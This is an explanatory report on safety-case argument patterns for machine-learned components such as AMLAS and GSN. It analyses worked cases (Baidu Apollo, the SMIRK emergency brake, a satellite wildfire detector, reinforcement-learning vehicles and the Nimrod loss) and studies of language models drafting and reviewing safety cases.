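Odu, Belle and Wang then applied the method to AMLAS. They studied the component of Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move. They first built a safety case by hand from the scoping, requirements and deployment patterns, using 16 artefacts. Two of them reviewed it against nine criteria and gave it an average score of 1.28, where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The refined version has 38 elements, including 15 goals, six strategies and five solutions.

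Next they asked GPT-4o to recreate the case five times under each of two conditions. In one, they gave it the patterns as predicates, an explanation of GSN, information about Apollo and an example of a completed safety case for a medical system. In the other, they gave it only a brief request for a safety case in GSN. They compared each result with the handmade case.

| Average score (1 is a perfect match) | With supplied knowledge | Brief request only |
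|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU, based on shared runs of words | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The difference is large but hard to interpret. The brief request did not include the AMLAS patterns, so there was no reason to expect GPT-4o to produce the same claims as the researchers. All the other inputs changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The supplied information also included artefacts that the researchers had made by hand after their own hazard analysis. GPT-4o did the last step, after people had done the part that requires the most knowledge of the system.

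Similarity scores are also a poor measure of whether a safety case is correct. Take the sentence "The detector finds a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres in at least 95% of camera frames". It has 20 words. If a model writes 8 in place of 80, the output still shares 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 runs of three and 13 of 17 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares when the lengths are equal:

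(19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

The calculation is original to this report. The score is high even though the requirement would not apply until the car was almost at the sign. A correct sentence with different wording could score far lower.

The handmade case is also an imperfect standard. One of its requirements limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to one millimetre, which is hardly plausible for a moving car or pedestrian, yet a model that copied this figure would gain points for it. Odu, Belle and Wang acknowledge that Apollo's developers have not reviewed the case.

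A better test would give the model artefacts with deliberate faults, such as a test report for the wrong version of the detector, and count how many faults it flagged before filling the pattern. This would measure the operations that need judgement. It would also suit current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o and would probably do much of the copying correctly.

Some newer systems may need different patterns, whether a developer or software fills them in. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action systems, which combine understanding the traffic scene, interpreting language and choosing driving actions. If such a system has no separate stop-sign detector, a developer can't name one in G1.1 or test its bounding boxes against MLR1.

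### Language models that review finished cases

Language models can also look for faults in a completed argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four assurance cases, including the one for Apollo. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is valid, whether it is expressed clearly enough and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, this produced

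4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 960 reviews

One of the researchers rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the averages over the three ratings.

| Model | Basic instructions | With step-by-step instructions | With steps and an example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
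| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Step-by-step instructions helped every model, but adding an example made little further difference. The reviews were less useful than the average scores suggest. With steps and an example, DeepSeek-R1 scored worse for usefulness (1.9 to 3.0) than for informativeness (1.1 to 1.3). Its reviews were detailed, but a developer could not always act on them, partly because the models often complained about missing documents that existed but were not in the prompt. A developer could avoid many of these complaints by supplying the documents along with the argument.

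The models also graded the assurance cases, but these grades are of little use because a team could look for a better one by trying another model. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15.

All four models missed some structural errors, both undeveloped elements and duplicate identifiers, though they consistently found at least half of the duplicates. In a safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers, two different goals are labelled G3, and only one has support. Gemini reported that both were unsupported. A short conventional program would find every duplicate and every unsupported goal, so there is little reason to rely on a language model for either.

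The more valuable comments were about the content of the argument. In the Apollo case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that a single set of operational testing logs supported two claims, G6.5 and G6.6, and might not cover both the design and the operation of the component. A structural check would accept this, because GSN allows one piece of evidence to support several claims. A human reviewer would still have to read the logs to find out whether the objection is right.

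The study does not show how many serious faults the models missed, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in the four cases. The models tested are well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores probably underestimate what a developer could get today. A team that wants to use a current model as a reviewer could plant known faults in a copy of its own safety case, such as a reversed implication in the support for G2.3, and count how many the model finds.

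## What complete instantiations reveal about the patterns

The fullest published safety case that fills the AMLAS patterns with real test results is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which covers the simulated emergency brake used in several earlier examples. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built SMIRK and wrote its safety case. They believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of the method's creators, and they have made the code, data and argument public.

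### How the SMIRK team filled the patterns

In SMIRK, when a radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. The core of the cage is a network that compresses the image of the object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. The safety case needed all 34 artefacts even though the team limited the operating environment to a country road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

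The team kept the general shape of the 2021 patterns but adapted most of them.

| Pattern | What the SMIRK team did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Listed two hazards in [E], missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", instead of allocated requirements | G1.1 has no measurable requirement to refer to |
| Requirements | Wrote one claim about finding pedestrians and another about rejecting unfamiliar objects | Ghost braking has its own branch |
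| Data | Kept the claims about all four types of data requirement | Each type has its own evidence |
| Learning | Left out the claim about the development process | The reasons for selecting the final model have no clear place |
| Verification | Used testing only, and added a claim that the verification data are sufficient | The argument covers the choice of test images |
| Deployment | Left out the claim that simulation is representative | This is reasonable, because SMIRK is designed to run in the simulator |

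A separate branch for ghost braking is a good idea, but its solution is the safety cage itself. A reviewer can learn from a description of the cage how the team hopes to prevent ghost braking, but not whether the cage works. The team should have cited its test results there, since they contain suitable evidence.

Two other claims have weak support. The team cites the verification log, [AA], as evidence that the test platform represents the operating platform, but the log covers the test data, the scoring and the testers' independence, not the platform. The claim about performance in service has no evidence, nor does it have any in the original pattern.

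The evidence for independence is much better. Semcon and the research institute RISE developed the model, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in the development.

### The results behind the verification claims

The testers ran the model on 208,884 verification images, of which 97% showed a pedestrian. They scored the detector alone and then with the safety cage.

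| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

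The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The team concluded that the component meets every requirement, but that conclusion depends on whether the limit in the last row is 1% or 3%. Under the requirement as written, the detector fails on false positives without the cage and on repeated misses with it.

The cage also causes the system to miss pedestrians, a problem that was barely visible during development. On the internal test data, it removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and added 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses. Results by pedestrian group show that 2,546 of these additional misses, or 92%, were of the only adult man in the verification data, a road worker. This figure was not in the cage's training data, so the cage probably treated him as an unfamiliar object.

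All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If the road worker appears in about as many close images as the child does, the component misses him in 8% or 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, although the average over all pedestrians is 3.2%. SMIRK's robustness requirements include identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance, so a reviewer could reasonably apply the limit to each type of pedestrian separately. The team instead examined the child in detail, as the most troublesome group.

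Once the cage has rejected an object, it also keeps rejecting it. SMIRK braked in all four system tests with the road worker and in four more with slightly altered speeds and distances. But if it failed in one of every 12 such encounters, it would still have about a 50% chance of passing eight independent tests.

The system tests also show that the argument about the component doesn't establish that the car is safe. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it hit them. The component worked as intended, so the claim about it can still be true, and the system's safety case has to address whether the car is safe in such a case.

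### Simulated objects, box scores and model selection

The SMIRK team found that a simulator is a poor source of negative examples, which are images of things other than pedestrians. A camera on a real road records bins, animals and shadows without anyone planning it, but nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it to a script. The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. They consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

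The low rate of false positives is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The shapes in the verification data come from only 40 scenarios, and the cage rejected all of them. If each scenario counts as one trial, this gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%, because 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.93. This bound applies only to cubes and pyramids. The rate per image looks much lower partly because nearly all the images contain a pedestrian, so there are few chances to mistake something else for one.

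The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what counts as an error. A box with an IoU below 0.5 is a false positive even if part of a real pedestrian is inside it. About half of the detector's 330 false positives within 80 metres were detections of children, and braking for them would have been correct. The requirement meant to limit ghost braking therefore also limits loosely drawn boxes. The team recommends internal training on these terms. A separate limit on detections in images without a pedestrian would fix the requirement.

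Developers also need a fitness function, a formula that ranks the models produced during training. YOLO's default gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an IoU limit of 0.5, and 90% to its mean over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The SMIRK team used only the score at 0.5 because it is easier to interpret. Suppose model A scores 0.99 at 0.5 and 0.70 on the mean, while model B scores 0.97 and 0.85. The default formula gives

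A: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.729

B: 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.862

With these invented scores, the default formula selects B, which draws tighter boxes, and the SMIRK formula selects A. The choice of formula is a safety decision, and the team warns that everyone on a project needs to agree on it. Neither formula is sensitive to the kind of harm the cage caused. With the cage, the number of misses within 80 metres rose fourteenfold, from 210 to 2,972, while average precision at 0.5 fell only from 0.9945 to 0.988.

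A developer could restore the claim about the development process, G4.7, and cite the reasons for the fitness function under it.

### The wildfire detector

Two of the AMLAS authors wrote another detailed case with engineers from Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that would run on eight small satellites and look for fires in their images. Each satellite would send a short text alert instead of a full image, so a ground station could receive 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds, compared with eight minutes for 30 images.

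The hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire or respond to a false alarm. The network must place a fire within six pixels, or 180 metres, of its true boundary, identify 95% of real fires and raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. It must meet these requirements across the land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons listed in a table.

The limit of 52 comes from FIRMS, a fire-alert service that uses NASA satellites. FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, and about 52 of these are false. The case covers only Oregon, but Hawkins and colleagues use the national figure unchanged. If Oregon had 200 real fires in a month, 52 false alerts would be about a fifth of all alerts, compared with about 1% for FIRMS.

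#### Internal tests

The developers tested the network on 1,000 image tiles and found eight misses and no false positives. They concluded that it finds 99.2% of fires, but that figure is based on all 1,000 tiles instead of only those with a fire. If fewer than 160 of the tiles contained a fire, the miss rate would exceed the permitted 5%.

The definition of a false positive is also lenient. A tile counts as one only if the IoU for the area without fire is below 0.99. A tile has 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, so if there is no real fire and the network marks k pixels as burning, the IoU is

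(2,304 − k) / 2,304

This falls below 0.99 only when k is at least 24. The network could therefore falsely report a fire of 23 pixels, about two hectares, without the results showing a false positive. The smallest fires it has to detect cover a single pixel.

#### Verification

People outside the development team gathered the verification images, and the network failed on every urban image because of false detections. Hawkins and colleagues had already noted in the data argument that the labels in the development data sometimes mark intense heat in cities as fire, and had accepted this as a common limitation of large data sets. They do not establish that the labels caused the failures, but the mislabelling would have given a reviewer who challenged the accuracy claim, G3.6, good reason to ask for more urban tests.

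They propose to record urban areas as a limitation of use. This is the right response, but the rest of the argument has to reflect it. The table of conditions still includes urban land, so the robustness claim is false until urban land is removed from the table. The satellites would also keep sending alerts from cities unless another component, such as a land-use map, filtered them out.

The verification images also omit fires between 30 and 100 metres long, which are in scope and are the ones an early-warning system most needs to catch. The images contain only fires longer than 100 metres or shorter than 30 metres, and those under 30 metres are outside the stated scope.

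#### Deployment

The network has not flown on the satellites, so the team tested it in a simulation that included real hardware, using recorded images of Oregon. FIRMS observations of the area were from different times and could not be used as the correct answers, so the testers judged the images by eye, under three sets of rules.

| Rules for doubtful cases | Missed fires | False detections |
|---|---|---|
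| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network meets the monthly limit of 52 false detections under the first two sets of rules and marginally misses it under the critical set. But the critical set produced 96, almost twice the limit. They also describe these counts as coming from one satellite pass, not a month of passes. Under the moderate rules, two similar passes would produce 54 false detections, which is already over the limit. Passes with fewer fires might produce fewer errors, so the team would need to simulate a typical month to support the claim.

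### Missed and false detections compared

The two teams chose their limits in different ways. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian that the system misses but can do nothing about ghost braking, so the team set a much stricter limit on false positives than on misses. The wildfire team aims to match an existing service on both hazards. This target is easy to explain, but it assumes that the existing service is safe enough and that its figures apply to the new region.

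A monthly limit on false alerts is more useful than a rate per image because it relates directly to how often firefighters could go to the wrong place. But it is harder to test, as the single satellite pass shows.

Both networks found most real targets but had more trouble rejecting false ones. Both teams required only that their data include negative examples. A better requirement would list the likely confusions and set a minimum number of examples for each, such as "at least 200 images of hot industrial roofs without a fire". The developer would have to justify each minimum in [M].

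None of these cases compares a team that used the patterns with one that wrote its argument without them. Testers found the urban failures by running the network on urban images, which a careful team might have done without AMLAS. To measure the benefit of the patterns, researchers could plant faults in a set of artefacts, give the same set to some teams with the patterns and others without, and count the faults each team finds.

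### Components that learn from rewards

The AMLAS patterns suit pedestrian and fire detection because a person or a simulator can label each image correctly. They only partly fit the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* recounts that the system's developers applied AMLAS to it, and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) bases the system's safety assurance on four clinical hazards. Nobody can check a recommended dose against a known correct one, so the claim about accurate data needs a different meaning. A safety requirement may also concern a series of decisions, because a sudden change in dose can harm a patient even when each dose would be acceptable alone.

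The delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL, the variant for reinforcement learning, shows that the requirements pattern remains necessary. Imrie and colleagues decide that the system's safety requirements need no translation because the learned component has complete control of the vehicle. One requirement is that the vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In tests, it spent an average of about 15.5 steps there per mission. That average could come from three missions with no time in these zones and a fourth with 62 steps, in which case a quarter of missions would violate the limit. The team should have translated the requirement into a limit on the share of missions that exceed 20 steps.

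The verifiers also use formal methods. They run 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. They then use a program called PRISM to calculate that the vehicle reaches its goal in 60.4% of missions and collides in 5.8%. These figures are close to the results of 500 random trials, but they are not strong independent support, because the model's probabilities also come from trials. The targeted tests near an obstacle, where the vehicle failed two requirements, were more informative.

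The printed formal properties contain an error that justification J5.2 should expose. They require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 (a collision) and at most 0.1 for state 3 (reaching the goal). The reported results suggest that the verifiers checked the intended properties.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between the data pattern and the learning pattern. Developers write the reward function in Stage 4, but it affects which situations the vehicle explores and therefore the completeness of its experience, which is a Stage 3 claim. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work. In the meantime, developers could record how often the vehicle visits each kind of situation in training and review the data argument after every change to the reward.

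The vehicle failed its targeted tests, so the example stops before a real deployment argument. Imrie and colleagues describe what such an argument would need, including a log of whole sequences of actions. For example, a vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its cargo without violating any of the listed requirements.

Other teams use only some of the patterns because their component already exists. Imrie and colleagues describe a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues that applies three stages of AMLAS to a finished reinforcement-learning component for a small research car, the Quanser QCar. The handmade case for Baidu's Apollo also omits three patterns, including verification. A team in this position may be unable to find out why the original developers chose their data or settings, which is a reason to omit the data and learning patterns. It has less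 reason to omit the verification pattern, because it can still gather new verification data and test the finished model independently.

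## How a completed template can fail to support its claim

The SMIRK and wildfire safety cases have nearly every AMLAS claim in place, yet some of the evidence does not support the claim above it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describe two extremes of template. One is a legal form for a will, where someone else has done the thinking and the user only fills in names and details. The other is a word-processor template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. They intend their own templates as scaffolding for the user's reasoning. A team that treats an AMLAS pattern like the form for a will can produce the same finished diagram as a team that has thought about every claim.

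The examples in this section use an imaginary driverless forklift in a frozen-food warehouse. Its camera feeds a person detector, which must detect anyone within 10 metres in at least 98% of encounters so that the forklift can stop.

### Five ways to fill a template badly

The simplest failure is to name a document instead of stating what it shows. Suppose the team fills the solution under G5.5, the claim about test results, with "Verification report 5", which records that the detector found the person in 960 of 1,000 encounters, below the minimum of 980. The diagram would look the same if the detector had found the person in 990. A GSN solution is only a reference, so the result belongs in the claim above it, for example "The detector found the person in 990 of 1,000 encounters, against a minimum of 980". A reviewer can check that claim against the report.

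A justification can also restate the claim it should defend. For J6.1, the justification of the operating scenarios in the 2021 deployment pattern, the team writes "The scenarios are representative because they cover the important situations in operation". This sentence could appear unchanged in any product's safety case. A real justification would be: "The 14 scenarios include every route on the site plan and all nine near misses that staff reported last year. They exclude the car park because a barrier keeps the truck out." A reviewer who knows that the barrier is often open can dispute the exclusion.

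Other failures come from the structure of the pattern. The warehouse has two trucks, each with an infrared lamp. Each truck passes its tests alone, but when they meet head-on, the lamps dazzle both cameras. The AMLAS patterns have no claim specifically about several copies of a component working near each other, so a completed template will omit this hazard unless someone includes the second truck in the environment description or the tests. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) advises teams to consider whether a pattern is appropriate before they use it, since most patterns generalise only to a limited extent.

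Teams may also treat process records as proof of how the component behaves. For G6.4, the claim about managing violated assumptions in operation, the forklift team cites signed sheets showing that staff clean the camera lens every morning. The lens may be dirty again by the afternoon, so the team needs to measure how many people the detector misses at the end of a shift. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, argue more generally that an argument from compliance with a process cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. Process records are still the right evidence for claims about a process, such as G5.2 on the independence of verification.

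Finally, a team may select only favourable evidence. Suppose it runs ten test sessions with 100 encounters each. In eight sessions the detector misses 7 people out of 800. In the other two, with low sun shining through the loading door, it misses 18 out of 200. Over all ten sessions it finds 97.5% of people, which is too low to pass. If the team discards the two sunny sessions as unusual, the figure rises to 99.1% and the detector passes. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look for explanations of bad results but accept good results as they are. Leaving out the two sessions would be reasonable only if the truck never worked in low sun, and then the environment description should exclude those conditions too.

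### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel touched a hot duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them was hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".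 Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

The gaps in this case were on record, labelled "Open". That label has much the same purpose as the hollow diamond that marks an undeveloped claim in GSN, and it gives no protection if nobody acts on it. At handover meetings, BAE Systems also gave the misleading impression that the work was complete, so people who relied on the presentation instead of the reports had little reason to look further.

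*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve general shortcomings of military safety cases, several of which match the failures above. Authors wrote safety cases only for compliance, in a repetitive format that amounted to secretarial work, and assumed the safety they were supposed to establish. Auditors examined the process more than the substance. Haddon-Cave also warns that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal is the conclusion the author wants to reach.

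In the same speech, he recounts seven traps described by the GSN researcher Tim Kelly. One is to write "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as support, when the log's contents are less clear-cut. Another is to be impressed by a large, colourful diagram, although the number of boxes doesn't indicate the quality of the argument.

Nimrod is a single case, investigated because the aircraft crashed, so it cannot show how common such failures are. It also concerned an old aircraft and did not test argument patterns. But the problem also occurred outside the military. Haddon-Cave cites evidence given to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom considered whether the safety case itself was adequate.

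Regulators have taken the criticism seriously. In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The guide for inspectors at ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on the same pitfalls.

### Fallacies in published arguments

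Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases that had not come to attention through an accident. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one independently, marked any reasoning they considered faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

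| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft in Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column is derived from the other three. The figure of 2 for the waste store excludes a criticism that the reviewers later withdrew.

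Of the 29 fallacies in the first case, 15 are instances of one repeated inference, so the case contained about 15 different mistakes. Patterns can multiply mistakes in the same way, because a developer who repeats a branch also repeats any fault in it. If the AMLAS verification pattern is missing a claim, a safety case with 22 copies of that pattern has the same gap in 22 places.

In one faulty step of the first case, the claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity. The other three were that the authors had specified various parts of the training. Naming a document instead of stating its findings creates a similar gap.

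In the whole-airspace case, the argument covered each region separately but not what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are safe, without considering how the parts interact. The two forklift trucks with infrared lamps are another example.

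The study is good evidence that mistakes of this kind reach published safety cases, but weak evidence about how often they do. The reviewers expected to find fallacies, the sample was small, and both aviation cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also examined only the form of the arguments, so a fallacy they listed does not mean the system was unsafe.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), her main paper on the subject, she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to support the claim that the forklift's detector is safe has little reason to design a test that would refute it.

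The bias may also affect the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's view that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people who present it, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the same bias does not badly affect civil aviation's DERs, engineers whom the US aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. Many of them work for the manufacturer.

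Ladkin's objection shows that a risk of bias does not by itself make an approval system fail. However, DERs check designs against detailed regulations, which limits their freedom to choose what counts as enough evidence. Developers using AMLAS have more freedom because they set many of the success criteria themselves.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of a project. But they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Their view carries some weight because Habli and Hawkins helped create AMLAS. Neither they nor Leveson's critics on the mailing list measure how much the bias distorts real arguments.

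### What patterns do well

The best reason to use patterns is that they can reveal missing claims. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) applies a set of York patterns to two real systems.

The first was a driverless off-road vehicle that navigated by satellite. Its safety requirements included staying on the last good path if the satellite signal failed. The pattern required a statement of how the software could contribute to a hazard, and the researchers realised the requirements did not contain one. They wrote "Software fails to plan safe path for vehicle when GPS signal is lost", which gave them a specific failure to argue about.

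The second was an aircraft system in which a monitor blocks unsafe commands. The developers had planned to test each unit of the monitor against its design. By following the pattern, the team saw that these tests would support safety only if the design correctly captured the safety properties. Claim G2.3 in AMLAS is meant to expose the same kind of gap.

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz report a similar benefit in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue* (2017). They collected 45 patterns and added some to an existing safety case of about 750 elements for a pump that delivers painkillers. One pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, neither of which the original case had stated explicitly.

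Neither study has a comparison group, so a careful review without patterns might have found the same gaps. York researchers also tested York patterns, and the creators of the catalogue tested the catalogue. *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case* (Yamamoto and Matsuno, 2013) applies patterns to a system for managing network devices, and *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* (Yamamoto, 2014) applies them to a smart-card system. Both Japanese papers start from mistakes that engineers make when learning to write such arguments. Greenwell and colleagues planned a controlled trial of their list of fallacies, in which students and engineers would look for faults in safety arguments and have their scores compared with a control group's.

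*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found safety cases useful for communicating arguments between disciplines. They complained, among other things, of a lack of tools and experienced staff. A shared pattern could help inexperienced authors and let reviewers find the same claim in the same place in each safety case, but interviews cannot show that the resulting systems are safer.

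Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak and note that engineers have reported very little reuse of patterns. They outline a study that would compare a GSN safety case for aircraft software with a hazard log and with the records that an aviation standard requires. The researchers would measure how well engineers understand the software's part in hazards, then count software-related incidents over five years. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that the study would be expensive.

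They also suggest that safety cases may work by prompting engineers to understand their system better. If so, some of the benefit comes from writing the justification, and a developer who pastes in a standard sentence loses that benefit even if the sentence is true.

AMLAS offers some protection against filling in templates mechanically, because its patterns require written justifications and a failure in verification sends the team back to earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, and they present patterns as a way to reduce this danger. A pattern removes leftover details from the previous project, such as the name of another warehouse, but its structure may still not suit the new project.

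### Defeaters and other remedies

A defeater gives a team a reason to look for contrary evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a test in which the forklift's detector missed 40 of 1,000 people. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on a claim without showing that it is false. For example, a team might discover that all 1,000 people in a successful test wore bright jackets, which the warehouse staff do not wear.

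Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by developing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also held two workshops on defeaters with government staff and outside experts on autonomous systems. As a team answers each defeater, it adds claims and evidence to the argument. The team could try to calculate how much confidence remains after all the doubts, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic. The team often has to judge whether a doubt is still significant.

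Some templates include tables of likely defeaters. These are helpful starting points, but a team can fill them in mechanically by copying the standard defeaters and marking each one "addressed". The work is more likely to be honest if some defeaters led the team to change a claim, the data or the system.

The templates follow Assurance 2.0, an approach in which authors also write side claims to explain why the supporting claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. This would help with the flight crew training argument, because its author would have had to explain how specifying a course shows that the course's design is valid, whereas GSN makes justifications optional. But Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity and expect users to supply them, so a hurried user could leave them out too.

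GSN puts a cross over an element that a challenge has defeated, which keeps the successful challenge visible. The Nimrod case shows why visibility is not enough, so the company also needs a rule that nobody may approve the detector while any challenge beneath G1.1 remains unresolved.

Independent review works only if the reviewers read the evidence, which QinetiQ did not do. One reviewer is also unlikely to find everything. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B found 4 of the 10 fallacies that reviewer A found, or 40%. If B found the same share of all the fallacies, and B found 8, the total would be

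8 / 0.4 = 20

The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about six would have escaped both. (This is an original estimate. It assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to spot, and the true number missed is probably higher because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious ones.)

People who operate and maintain the system should take part as well. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

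### A defeater from start to finish

Suppose the forklift team fills in the data-relevance claim, G3.4, with "The images in all three data sets are relevant to the warehouse, because the truck's own camera recorded them there." The solution is a data validation report that lists the camera, location and date of every image. The element is well filled, with a specific reason and matching evidence.

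At a review meeting, a mechanic mentions that staff fitted a clear plastic guard over the camera after the team recorded the images. The reviewer writes an undercutting defeater: "The detector will see every person through a guard, but no image in the data was taken through one." The report is still accurate, but the defeater challenges the step from the report to the claim.

The team tests the plastic guard rather than offering the opinion that it is clear. It mounts two identical cameras side by side, puts a three-month-old guard over one, and runs the detector on both recordings of 400 encounters with people.

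| | Found through the guard | Missed through the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the guard | 380 | 14 |
| Missed without the guard | 2 | 4 |

The detector finds 394 people without the guard, or 98.5%, but only 382 through it, or 95.5%. The results differ in 16 encounters, and 14 of these go against the guard. If the guard made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 14 going against it would be

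(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.002

Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The images differ from those in service in a way that affects detection. This is a rebutting defeater, so the team marks G3.4 as defeated.

Removing the guard would restore the claim, but the lens would soon break. The team decides to record new images through guards that have been in use for up to six months, and uses only these for the internal test and verification data. The development data also includes the old images, because they still show the warehouse and its staff. The team changes the data requirements to match and rewrites the claim: "All test and verification images, and at least half of the development images, come from the truck's camera behind a guard in use for up to six months." It explains why half is enough in the justification report, [M].

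After retraining, the detector misses 2 people in 400 new encounters. This gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1.6%, which is within the 2% limit, provided that the encounters are independent and typical of the warehouse. This result belongs under G5.5, while the evidence for G3.4 is the new validation report, which lists the age of the guard for every image.

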